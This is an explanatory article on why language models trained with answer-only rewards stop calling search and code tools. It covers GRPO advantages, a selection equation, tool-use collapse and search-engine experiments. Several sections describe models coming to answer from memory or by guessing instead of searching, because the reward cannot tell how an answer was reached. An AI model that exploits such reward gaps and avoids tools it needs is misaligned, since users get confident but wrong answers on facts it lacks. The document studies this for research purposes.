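# Why tool-using language models stop calling tools when only the answer is rewarded

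## How a model is trained to use tools when only the answer is rewarded

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The facts it can state on its own come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which stay fixed after training ends. Developers can connect the model to tools, such as a search engine for newer facts, a Python interpreter for exact arithmetic, or a function that enlarges part of an image. The model calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. A surrounding program runs the request and adds the result to the model's text.

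Many developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to use tools. The model attempts many questions, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An outcome-only reward depends only on the final answer. It is easy to set up because it needs only questions with known answers, not worked examples of good searching, and it can work well. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights this way, and it reached an average accuracy of 0.431 on seven question sets. A model of the same size that received retrieved passages once, along with the question, reached 0.304. In some training runs, however, the model gradually stops calling its tools.

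### One question from start to finish

A rollout is one complete attempt at a question. Jin and colleagues instruct the model to reason first, search if it finds that it lacks some knowledge, and answer directly if it needs nothing more. Searching is therefore optional from the first step of training.

In one example, the model has to find the city and state where the singer behind the perfume Curious was born. The trained model first reasons that it needs to find out about the perfume, then writes a search query between two markers. When the closing marker appears, the program pauses the model, sends the query to the search engine and inserts the results into the model's text, by default the top three passages from a copy of Wikipedia. The model then continues from there. One passage names Britney Spears, so the model searches for her birthplace and receives a passage that gives McComb,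 Mississippi. It runs one more search, on McComb itself, and then writes its answer between a final pair of markers. The rollout ends when the model gives its answer or reaches its limit on actions, which is four in this setup.

The third search added nothing the model needed. Jin and colleagues interpret it as self-verification, and it is also close to a decorative call, meaning a tool call whose output doesn't affect the answer. Jin and colleagues gave the same question to a model they had trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine. That model named Beyoncé as the singer and answered "Houston".

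Running code uses the same loop. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave a model that reads images one tool that crops and enlarges a region of the picture and another that executes Python. The model could make at most eight calls per question. When the model writes a block of code, the program runs it and adds the output to the text, and the model continues from there. A rollout is tool-using if it contains at least one call and tool-free otherwise. Both kinds are allowed, and both end in a scored answer.

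### How the answer gets its score

The simplest scorer is exact match, which gives 1 if the answer is the same string as the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Jin and colleagues used only this scorer. It is strict, so "McComb" scores 0 if the reference is "McComb, Mississippi".

Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Searcher*, used it as a training reward, in the form

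F1 = 2 × IN / (PN + RN)

where PN is the number of words in the model's answer, RN the number in the reference, and IN the number they share. "McComb" now scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or 0.67, and "Houston" still scores 0.

A third method gives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer to another language model, which judges whether the two answers agree in meaning. For testing, Song and colleagues used both such a judge and cover exact match, a looser string test that accepts any answer containing the reference. On one question set in their comparison, an older method that alternates reasoning with retrieval scored 0.492 under the string test and 0.114 under the judge. Accuracy figures from studies with different scorers are therefore not comparable.

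What all these scorers share is their input. A survey by Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, writes the outcome-only reward as

R(q, τ) = g(ŷ(τ), y\*)

Here q is the question, τ is the whole rollout, ŷ(τ) is the answer at its end, y\* is the reference answer, and g is the scorer. The rollout includes the searches and the reasoning, but g receives only the answer. Many systems add a small reward for formatting the response correctly, with the markers in the right places. A rollout without tool calls can earn this reward at least as easily as one with them.

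### From the score to the update

A reward of 1 means little until one knows how the model usually does on the same question. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), supplies the comparison by sampling a group of rollouts for each question. Jin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both sampled five. Each rollout i, with reward r_i, then receives an advantage:

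A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of five rollouts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other three get 0. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.49, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82. The update makes the tokens in correct rollouts more probable and those in wrong rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Two limits keep the model from changing too fast. One caps how much a single update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and the other penalises drift from a fixed reference copy of the model.

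When all the rollouts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model then learns nothing from that question, apart from the pull of the drift penalty. Under an outcome-only reward, all tokens in a rollout also share one advantage, so training makes a sensible query less likely when a later mistake leads to a wrong answer, and makes a pointless query more likely when the answer is correct.

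Some studies use an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a second network to estimate the expected reward and uses that estimate as the baseline. Jin and colleagues obtained their 0.431 with PPO and the same reward.

A rollout includes text returned by tools, which the model did not write. If the update covered this text, a correct answer would push the model towards producing encyclopedia passages itself, which is not part of learning to search. *R-Search* (2025) describes the damage as noise in the gradient (the direction of the update) and a mismatch with the intended objective. Developers therefore mask the returned text by leaving its tokens out of the loss, the quantity from which the training program computes the update. In a test by Jin and colleagues, the 7-billion-weight model averaged 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without it. The model still reads the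 masked text and can use it in everything it writes afterwards. After a successful search, the update reinforces the model's own reasoning, its choice to search, the wording of its query and its answer.

### What the reward leaves out

Take an invented group of five rollouts on the perfume question, scored by exact match.

| How the rollout reaches its answer | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
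| Searches twice and reads the birthplace in a passage | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.82 |
| Recalls the singer and the birthplace without searching | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.82 |
| Guesses a town and happens to be right | McComb, Mississippi | 1 | +0.82 |
| Searches but misreads a passage | New Orleans, Louisiana | 0 | −1.22 |
| Names the wrong singer without searching | Houston, Texas | 0 | −1.22 |

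A correct answer earns the same reward whether the model searched for it, remembered it or guessed it, and the update reinforces all three behaviors equally. The difference matters a lot to a user, because searching would probably also work for a question about another singer, while recall works only if the model happens to have the fact stored in its weights, and a lucky guess doesn't help with other questions.

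Parametric memory is what a model can state from its trained weights, without looking anything up. Researchers usually measure it by having the model answer a set of questions with no tool available, a task that *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) called closed-book question answering. The model's accuracy on this task is its closed-book accuracy, which tends to rise with model size. In *NanoKnow* (2026), larger versions of a small open model answered more questions closed-book, and a helpful passage gave them a smaller relative gain on average.

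Closed-book accuracy measures memory imperfectly because it also counts lucky guesses. It also changes during training. The 7-billion-weight model of Jin and colleagues averaged 0.181 without retrieval before any further training, and 0.271 after reinforcement learning on the same training questions without a search engine. Some of that gain may come only from neater answers, since under exact match an extra word makes an answer count as wrong.

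### Counting tool calls

Many training logs show the mean number of calls per rollout. That figure mixes two quantities. The tool initiation rate is the share of rollouts that make at least one call. Call depth is the mean number of calls among the rollouts that make any. Multiplying the two gives the mean number of calls per rollout, so the mean can fall because either of them falls. An invented example with 100 rollouts:

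| | Rollouts with a call | Call depth | Total calls | Mean calls per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 80 | 3 | 240 | 2.4 |
| Later, if fewer rollouts search | 40 | 3 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Later, if the same number search less | 80 | 1.5 | 120 | 1.2 |

In the middle row, the model has stopped consulting a source in 40 rollouts and answers from its weights alone. In the bottom row, it still looks something up in all 80, perhaps with better queries. A chart of mean calls would look the same in both cases.

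Hu and colleagues tested one of their models before and after reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward. Its tool initiation rate fell from 50.6% to 5.4%, while its call depth rose from 5.6 to 6.3. Mean calls per rollout, the product of the two, dropped from about 2.8 to 0.3, entirely because fewer rollouts called a tool. Call depth covers only the rollouts that called a tool, so its rise doesn't show that the model had become more thorough.

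Tool-use collapse is a fall in the tool initiation rate towards zero during training, whether or not accuracy suffers. Tool avoidance is answering without a tool when a call would have helped. A run can show collapse with little avoidance if the model answers as well without tools as with them.

### The question sets

Much of the evidence on search comes from four sets of multi-hop questions, which require finding one fact in order to find another.

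- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), holds about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs.
- 2WikiMultiHopQA, which Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, holds 192,606 questions that a program generated from templates, Wikipedia and the fact database Wikidata.
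- MuSiQue, by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), holds about 25,000 questions that chain two to four simple ones, such as what currency people use in the place where Billy Giles died.
- Bamboogle is a small set of multi-hop questions that researchers use only for testing, and Li and colleagues place it with HotpotQA among questions that take several searches but follow a clear path.

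The question sets differ in how often a model can answer correctly by guessing or taking a shortcut. Yang and colleagues found that 6 of 100 sampled HotpotQA answers were yes or no. In 2WikiMultiHopQA, about half the questions compare things, such as which of two people was born first, and guessing gets many of those right. Trivedi and colleagues give an example of a shortcut in HotpotQA, a question about the author of a particular book, who is best known for a certain satirical novel. A model can answer it without working out who wrote the book, because the accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel. When they built MuSiQue, they used test models to check whether the later question in a linked pair could be answered without the earlier one, and filtered out the pairs where it could.

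Jin and colleagues' results without retrieval, for three sizes of the same model family, show the effect (exact match):

| Question set | 3 billion weights | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.149 | 0.183 | 0.217 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.253 |
| MuSiQue | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.045 |
| Bamboogle | 0.024 | 0.120 | 0.160 |

The larger models do clearly better on three of the sets, as expected if they remember more. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the score stays close to 0.25, about what a model would get by tossing a coin on half the questions and failing the rest. That fits guessing better than memory, although Jin and colleagues did not test this explanation. A model in training can therefore earn a fair amount of reward on this set without searching or knowing the relevant fact.

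When only the answer is rewarded, a model can almost stop calling tools while its accuracy improves. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports this for a model trained with image tools. A developer cannot tell from the accuracy curve alone whether the model has stopped making unnecessary calls or calls it needs to answer correctly.

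## Why this reward can make tool calls disappear

If rollouts with a tool call fail more often than rollouts without one, training with an outcome-only reward makes tool calls less likely, and they can disappear.

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose GRPO samples eight rollouts for one question. Four call a tool, and two of these are correct. The other four answer directly, and three are correct. The mean reward is 5/8, or 0.625, and the standard deviation is 0.484. A correct rollout therefore has an advantage of +0.77, and a wrong one has an advantage of −1.29.

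| | Correct | Wrong | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-using rollouts | 2 at +0.77 | 2 at −1.29 | −1.03 |
| Tool-free rollouts | 3 at +0.77 | 1 at −1.29 | +1.03 |

(The sums use unrounded advantages.)

The tokens that open a tool call get the advantage of their whole rollout. In this group, the advantages sum to −1.03 over the rollouts that call the tool and +1.03 over those that answer directly. The update therefore makes a call less likely the next time this question comes up, even though two of the four calls led to correct answers and the reward does not depend on whether a tool was called.

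In a single group, with only four rollouts of each kind, a useful tool will sometimes look worse than no tool by chance. Over thousands of groups, these chance differences tend to cancel out, and the underlying difference in accuracy determines whether training makes tool calls more or less common.

### The selection equation

Hu and colleagues derived an equation for how this pressure changes the tool initiation rate during training. Take a single question. Let I be the probability that a rollout calls a tool, C the accuracy of tool-using rollouts and D the accuracy of tool-free ones. Overall accuracy is then

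A = I·C + (1 − I)·D

The derivation starts from an idealised update. At each small step of size h, the new probabilities of all possible rollouts are the ones that maximise expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the current probabilities. The penalty is 1/h times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The solution multiplies the probability of each rollout by e^(hR), where R is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and then rescales everything so that the probabilities sum to 1. As h shrinks towards zero, the probability p of any one rollout changes at the rate

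dp/dt = (R − A)·p

A correct rollout gains probability and a wrong one loses it, each in proportion to the probability it already has. To get the initiation rate, add this up over all tool-using rollouts. Their total probability is I, and the correct ones among them have a total probability of I·C, so

dI/dt = I·C − A·I = I·(C − A)

Putting in the formula for A turns C − A into (1 − I)(C − D), which gives

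dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D)

The initiation rate rises when C is above D and falls when it is below. The factor I(1 − I) is largest when I is 50% and close to zero when I is near 0% or 100%, so the rate changes fastest when the model calls a tool about half the time. For the group of eight, multiplying the right-hand side by the group size and dividing by the standard deviation gives 8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.50 − 0.75) / 0.484, or −1.03, which is negative because C is below D.

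The same steps give dA/dt = A(1 − A) for overall accuracy and dC/dt = C(1 − C) for the accuracy of tool-using rollouts, neither of which can be negative. In this idealised setting, overall accuracy rises whether tool use grows or dies out, and tool-using rollouts become more accurate even as they become rarer. We should therefore expect accuracy to rise during a collapse in tool use.

Hu and colleagues warn that the equation only approximates GRPO. It leaves out sampling noise, the limits on how far one update can go, and the use of a single network to answer every question. One unit of time in the equation is the time in which the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of about 2.7, not a training step. The figures in the next part are calculated from the equation, not measured.

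### How far tool use falls on one question

Let the model start with an initiation rate of 50%, an accuracy of 0.45 with the tool and 0.60 without it.

| Time | Initiation rate | Accuracy with tool | Accuracy without tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 47% | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 44% | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 43% | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The decline stops because both accuracies approach 1 and the gap between them closes. Wrong rollouts of both kinds fade away, while all correct rollouts grow by the same factor. In the end only correct rollouts remain, in the proportions they had at the start. The final initiation rate is therefore the share of the initially correct rollouts that used a tool:

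I∞ = I₀·C₀ / A₀ = 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.525 = 0.43

A fall from 50% to 43% is too small to call a collapse. For the rate to settle at 5% on a single question, tool-free rollouts would have to start out 19 times as accurate as tool-using ones, for example 0.76 against 0.04. A drop as large as the one Hu and colleagues measured, from 50.6% to 5.4%, is easier to explain if the accuracy gap doesn't close.

If the gap stays at −0.15, the log-odds of calling, ln(I / (1 − I)), fall by 0.15 per unit of time, and the initiation rate I approaches zero.

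| Initiation rate, starting from 50% | Time needed with a constant gap of −0.15 |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7 units |
| 10% | 15 units |
| 5% | 20 units |
| 2% | 26 units |

The derivation doesn't allow a constant gap because it assumes that probability can move freely towards whichever rollouts succeed, but real systems are less flexible. If a search engine finds a useful passage for only 60% of sensible queries, changing the model's weights won't make it find one every time. Accuracy with the tool may then stall near 0.6, while accuracy without it climbs towards 1 on facts the model has memorised. Training also keeps introducing new questions, on which the model has had no chance to close the gap.

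### Why tool-using rollouts can be less accurate

Every rollout has to end in the right answer to be rewarded, but one that uses a tool also needs a valid call, a useful result and enough room to finish, and any of these can go wrong.

Some calls never run because the model writes them incorrectly. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) describes small models that begin, during reinforcement learning, to confuse the special tokens that open a tool call with those that end a message. They combine these tokens in ways the surrounding program cannot parse. The models keep part of the underlying skill, but a shift in the probabilities of a few tokens is enough to hide it.

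Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that formatting matters. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, they added a reward for following the required format, including the markers around search queries. With PPO, the average accuracy of a 3-billion-weight model without instruction training rose from 0.303 to 0.389. The instruction-trained version, which presumably made fewer formatting errors to begin with, improved only from 0.325 to 0.334.

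Malformed calls can also make the measured gap understate the pressure against calling. Hu and colleagues count a rollout as tool-using only if it attempts to run a supported tool, so a rollout whose only call is unreadable lowers D instead of C. The update still makes the tokens that opened the failed call less likely.

A valid call may also fail to help. Code can crash, or run without errors but compute the wrong quantity. A crop can miss the part of the image that matters. How much a search helps depends largely on the engine, which Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested by training the same 7-billion-weight model with four search engines, keeping the rest of the method the same. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, while E5 compares numerical representations of meaning. Recall here measures how well the engine finds the relevant material.

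| Search engine during training | Average recall | Average accuracy | Search calls during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.000 | 0.241 | Fall quickly |
| BM25 | 0.176 | 0.352 | Rise gradually |
| E5, approximate search | 0.261 | 0.379 | Stay moderate |
| E5, exact search | 0.304 | 0.430 | Stay moderate |

When the search tool returned random passages, it could only distract the model, which soon stopped using it. This is collapse without avoidance, since no call would have helped. With BM25, a weak search engine, the model learned to search more, because one search often wasn't enough but several refined queries could find what it needed. Poor retrieval therefore doesn't always lead to collapse. It depends on whether further calls can still make a correct answer more likely than answering from memory.

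Limits on length and on the number of turns can also penalise tool use. In *Mini-o3*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find small details in large images by zooming in, and limited each rollout to six turns and 32,000 tokens. A rollout that hit either limit had no answer and scored 0, which happened to more than 20% of rollouts at the start of training. Many of these may have been on the way to a correct answer, but the update made them less likely, as it did other failed rollouts.

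The effect on the gap can be large. Suppose tool-using rollouts that finish are correct 60% of the time, the same as tool-free ones, but a fifth of tool-using rollouts reach the limit before finishing and count as wrong. Their overall accuracy is then 48%, a gap of −12 percentage points, even though the tool did no harm in the rollouts that finished. Lai and colleagues removed this penalty by setting the advantage of unfinished rollouts to zero. In later tests with a higher limit, about 14% of that model's correct answers took eight turns or more, compared with about 1% for a model trained with the penalty. This experiment concerned how long the model kept using the tool, not whether it started, but the same penalty applies to any rollout that needs several calls.

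Finally, a tool adds little on questions the model can already answer. If direct answers are correct 95% of the time, even a perfect tool can raise accuracy by only five percentage points, and if one tool-using rollout in ten fails for technical reasons, using the tool is less accurate than answering directly. *Pixel Reasoner* (Su, Wang et al., 2025) describes a "learning trap" that arises when this combines with inexperience. A model that has just begun to use image tools makes many mistakes with them, and many of its training questions don't require them. It gets more negative feedback when it uses the tools than when it reasons in text, so it stops using them before it learns to use them well.

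### A penalty for each call

Developers sometimes subtract a little reward for every call, because calls cost time and money. The reward is then no longer outcome-only, but the same derivation works if C and D stand for average reward instead of accuracy. If a tool-using rollout pays an average penalty of c, the equation becomes

dI/dt = I(1 − I)(C − D − c)

where C and D are accuracies as before. With no penalty, tool use on a single question levels off once both kinds of rollout are always correct. With a penalty, tool-using rollouts still earn less at that point. A penalty of 0.15 has the same effect as a constant accuracy gap of −0.15, and the initiation rate heads towards zero even if the tool never makes a mistake. The equation predicts growth only if the tool raises accuracy by more than the penalty.

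In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of collapse with OTC-PO, an earlier method that rewards correct answers for using fewer calls. OTC-PO measures efficiency against the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout of the group, so one correct answer without a tool call sets the standard at zero. In their run with a 27-billion-weight model, the average fell to 0.01 calls per rollout after step 300. Their runs with 4- and 9-billion-weight models did not collapse. This might be because larger models can usually answer more from memory, but they did not test this.

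### How the habit spreads to other questions

So far the equation has treated every question separately. If a model could adjust its behaviour question by question, it would stop calling tools where they hurt and keep calling them where they help. Models can learn to do this in the right conditions. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a small model two types of arithmetic problem. Some asked for the result of a series of steps, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number. They first taught the model to reason both forwards and backwards, each of which suited one type of problem, and the model chose between them at random.

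After GRPO training with an outcome-only reward, the model learned to match the method to the problem and reached at least 95% accuracy on both types of problem. When 90% of the training problems favoured forward reasoning, the model still used backward reasoning for the other 10%.

Those two types of problem look different on the page, but questions about facts a model has memorised often look the same as questions about facts it hasn't. "Where was this singer born?" has the same form for a world-famous singer and an obscure one. The model has to judge whether it knows the answer, and it may judge badly. Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, tested a 4-billion-weight model on questions about little-known subjects. It answered only 29% correctly, yet it almost never searched. Its tendency to open a tool call was nearly the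 same for well-known and little-known subjects.

Their main experiment suggests why a change in tool use could carry over from one question to another. They compared the model's internal state on questions where it was most inclined to call a tool with its state on questions where it was least inclined, and took the average difference. Varying how much of this difference they added while the model ran moved its call rate from near zero to between 79% and 100% with a search engine, a calculator or Python. Subtracting the difference also made calls less likely with six tools not used to find it, including translation, email and weather tools. The inclination to call a tool therefore seems to have a component that many questions and tools share. If reinforcement learning weakens that component on questions whose answers the model already knows, it may weaken it on other questions too.

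This is still indirect evidence, because Chen and colleagues changed the internal state of finished models and did not track how it changes during reinforcement learning. They also found some evidence to the contrary. When they increased a model's inclination to call, the new searches were mostly about little-known subjects on which it could not answer questions. The model therefore contains some information about the limits of its knowledge, which training could in principle use, but it is uncertain whether training usually does. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics consistently pushed models towards one dominant style of output, which is less encouraging than the result of the arithmetic experiment.

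An invented example shows what happens in the extreme case, where the model has one initiation rate for all questions.

| | Known questions (80%) | Unknown questions (20%) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with tool | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy without tool | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Gap | −0.20 | +0.40 | −0.08 |

The average gap is negative, so the shared rate falls. As it goes from 50% to zero, the training curve rises throughout, with overall accuracy improving from 0.70 to 0.74, but accuracy on the unknown questions drops from 0.30 to 0.10. A model that called the tool only on unknown questions would reach an overall accuracy of 0.82. With a large enough share of unknown questions, the average gap would turn positive.

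### Why recovery is difficult

A tool can become more useful later in training, for instance when the questions get harder. In the equation, a positive gap then raises the initiation rate again. But GRPO learns only from the rollouts it samples, and after a collapse very few of them contain a tool call. If each rollout calls a tool with probability I, a group of eight contains at least one tool call with probability 1 − (1 − I)^8.

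| Initiation rate | Groups of eight with at least one tool-using rollout |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 2% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

At a 2% call rate, 85% of groups contain no tool-using rollout, so GRPO can't compare direct answers with tool use. Some of the remaining groups don't help either. Suppose the tool gives the right answer half the time on a question that the model always gets wrong without it. Only about 8% of groups then contain a successful call. If that call is the only correct rollout among the eight, it gets a strong signal, with an advantage of +2.65. But if all eight rollouts are correct because the model can answer without the tool, a successful call has an advantage of zero.

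As the model calls tools less often, it also gets less practice at writing queries and reading results. Its direct answers continue to improve, so the gap between its direct and tool-assisted answers can grow after tool use has become rare.

Something similar can happen to a model that hardly calls tools to begin with. Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained two models of the same size to search, one general-purpose and one specialised in reasoning. The reasoning model had trouble formatting its search calls correctly, so it rarely made a successful search. With PPO it learned slowly and reached an average accuracy of 0.344, compared with 0.434 for the general-purpose model. With GRPO its training collapsed and it ended at 0.100, compared with the general-purpose model's 0.420. The researchers attribute the difference between the algorithms to PPO's steadier updates.

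Tool use can still recover, because each update covers many groups of rollouts. Hu and colleagues sampled 2,560 rollouts per update, so at an initiation rate of 2%, about 51 rollouts would contain a call. The rate in one of their models recovered from 2.9% to 19.1%. In another, which was trained on different demonstrations before reinforcement learning, it fell to 0.12%, or about three rollouts with a call per update.

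### Does GRPO simply prefer short outputs?

A rival explanation does not depend on accuracy. Tool-using rollouts are usually longer, and the standard form of GRPO has a known length bias. It adds up the token contributions in a rollout and divides by the number of tokens (*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, 2026). A token in a 100-token rollout therefore counts four times as much as a token in a 400-token rollout with the same advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that this favours shorter correct answers. If a direct answer and a long search are both correct, the update reinforces each token of the direct answer more strongly.

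Wrong answers complicate this, because the same division shrinks the penalty on each token of a long wrong rollout. If each tool-using rollout in the group of eight has 400 tokens and each tool-free one has 100, the push on the choice to call is −1.03/400 and the push on the choice to answer directly is +1.03/100. The division changes the size of these pushes, but both still favour direct answers. If both kinds of rollout were equally accurate, each sum would be zero and would stay zero after dividing by length.

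The calculation assumes that correct and wrong rollouts of the same kind are equally long, but they often aren't. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* shows a GRPO run in which wrong responses tended to be longer than correct ones. Such differences can change the result in either direction. Length bias might also act indirectly, by favouring tool-using rollouts that stop searching too early and so get more answers wrong.

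Experiments suggest that length bias is at most part of the explanation. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the bias's effect in GRPO as not very significant, because the contributions of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. It found a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that limits updates per response instead of per token. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, tool use collapsed even with a version of the loss that reduces the length bias.

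The search-engine experiment of Jin, Yoon and colleagues is more informative about whether calls rise or fall. They kept the algorithm fixed and changed only the search results. Calls fell with random passages and rose with BM25, whereas a general preference for short outputs would have reduced calls in both cases. Their use of PPO would not have ruled out a length effect on its own, since *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same length bias in several popular PPO programs.

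Tool use grows in other runs, as the selection equation predicts when C is greater than D. With a constant gap of +0.15, the initiation rate would rise from 50% to 95% in 20 units of time, the same time it would take to fall to 5% with a gap of −0.15. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the average from less than one working call per rollout to about one on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy also improved. That run used a different algorithm, RLOO, so it provides little evidence about GRPO's length bias. But Hu and colleagues used GRPO with the same reward and questions for all their main runs, and in one of them the initiation rate rose to about 75%.

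## What happened in models trained to search

When models trained to search were rewarded only for their answers, at least one did not search at all, while others came to search on every question, including many they could answer from memory.

### A model that skipped retrieval

Song and colleagues described the first kind in March 2025. They trained two open models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, in two stages. In the first stage, they rewarded the model for searching, whether or not its answer was right. In the second, they rewarded correct answers and penalised bad formatting. When they left out the first stage, the Llama model answered directly without searching.

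The paper mentions this in a single sentence, only for the Llama model, and gives no retrieval curve or accuracy figure. It is unclear whether the model stopped searching during training or hardly searched to begin with; the latter would be a failure to learn rather than a collapse. Either way, a little practice in the first stage prevented it. That stage used only 350 questions, compared with about 8,100 in the second.

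### Does the scoring rule matter?

Song and colleagues also trained the Qwen model with three answer rewards. The table gives the results in per cent, all measured by cover exact match.

| Reward during training | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 62.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 39.7 |
| Cover exact match | 65.0 | 59.2 | 54.4 | 59.5 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 65.4 | 63.6 | 52.8 | 60.6 |

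The model trained on exact match wrote the shortest responses and the one trained on F1 the longest. Shorter responses could come from fewer searches or briefer reasoning. Song and colleagues don't claim that exact match discourages searching, and they plot the number of retrievals without giving figures or discussing them. On HotpotQA the exact-match model scored about twice the 32.4 that GPT-4o-mini, a larger commercial model, reached without retrieval, so it was presumably still searching there. Its 29.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA is close to what guessing achieves, which could mean that it had stopped searching on those questions or that it searched badly. The rewards also differed in scale, since the two matching rules gave +1 or −1 and F1 gave between 0 and 1.

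In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful comparison on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it on MuSiQue with GRPO, using groups of five rollouts, and changed only the reward. The three rewards were exact match, F1, and F1 with a floor, which gave 0.1 to a well-formed answer that shared no words with the reference. They trained the model three times with each reward, using different seeds, the numbers that fix the order of the questions and the random sampling.

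The untrained model averaged 0.092 on seven question sets. After at most 180 training steps, the best versions averaged 0.271 with the exact match reward, 0.305 with F1 and 0.307 with the floor. Exact match scored lowest at all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, a reward picked in advance would have a 1 in 27 chance of scoring lowest all three times, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

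Calls fell in these runs, but not to anywhere near zero. This is how one seed developed over 310 steps:

| | F1 | F1 with floor | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean calls per rollout | 6.6 → 3.4 | 6.5 → 4.3 | 6.5 → 6.2 |
| Rollouts cut off at the length limit | 63% → 1% | 63% → 1% | 62% → 36% |
| Rollouts without a valid answer | 72% → 1% | 72% → 1% | 72% → 37% |

At the start of training, most rollouts kept searching until they hit the 8,192-token limit and scored 0. Jayadas and colleagues suspect that this limit acted as a hidden penalty on length. With F1 as the reward, the model gains by finishing even when its answer is only partly right, whereas with exact match a finished wrong answer earns no more than an unfinished one. Their evidence is correlational, and they did not vary the limit. Still, if the model went from 6.6 calls to 3.4 because it learned to finish, it was not avoiding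 its tool. Making fewer calls did not in itself make the model more accurate, since in seven of the nine runs the versions that searched more tended to score higher.

The exact-match reward was associated with shorter responses in the 7-billion-weight model of Song and colleagues and with longer rollouts in this one, so it seems to have no fixed effect on how much a model writes or searches. Which reward gives better accuracy can also vary. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of models with 3 billion weights or more in which F1 did worse than exact match because the model stopped giving final answers.

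### Searches that go wrong

A model can also keep searching but do it badly. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using exact match as the only reward, then checked their rollouts for three faults: not searching at all, sending the same query twice, and sending an invalid query, such as one with a missing marker or only punctuation.

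In the model with 3 billion parameters, 23.36% of rollouts had at least one of these faults. The retrieved text contained the right answer in 43.2% of the faulty rollouts, compared with 64.5% of the others. For the larger model, the figures were 37.4% and 67.9%. Hard questions may explain some of this difference, since they can lead to both repeated queries and failed searches.

Wang and colleagues show the share of rollouts without any search only in a chart, but their other figures set an upper limit on it. A rollout that doesn't search retrieves nothing, so it always counts as a failure to find the answer. The smaller model's rollouts were faulty 23.4% of the time, and 56.8% of the faulty ones failed to find the answer. At most 13% of its rollouts (0.234 × 0.568) can therefore have skipped searching, so its tool initiation rate was at least 87%. The same calculation gives at least 93%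 for the larger model.

These models had not collapsed, and skipping the search was not their main problem. Of the rollouts that failed to find the answer, 33.3% of the smaller model's and 19.6% of the larger model's had one of the three faults. The rest contained well-formed, distinct queries that didn't retrieve the right passage.

Repeated searches can become less common under this kind of reward. *ModalSearcher* (2026) describes a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, with 90% of the reward based on the answer and 10% on valid formatting. Repeated searches, defined as similar queries with overlapping results, declined overall while accuracy rose.

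### When the answer isn't in the library

The faults so far are in the model, but the document collection can also be faulty. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026), Zhao, Ding and colleagues checked the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search studies use and found that it lacked 295,331 of the documents that HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue list as evidence for their answers. Of their own 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on evidence that no search could retrieve.

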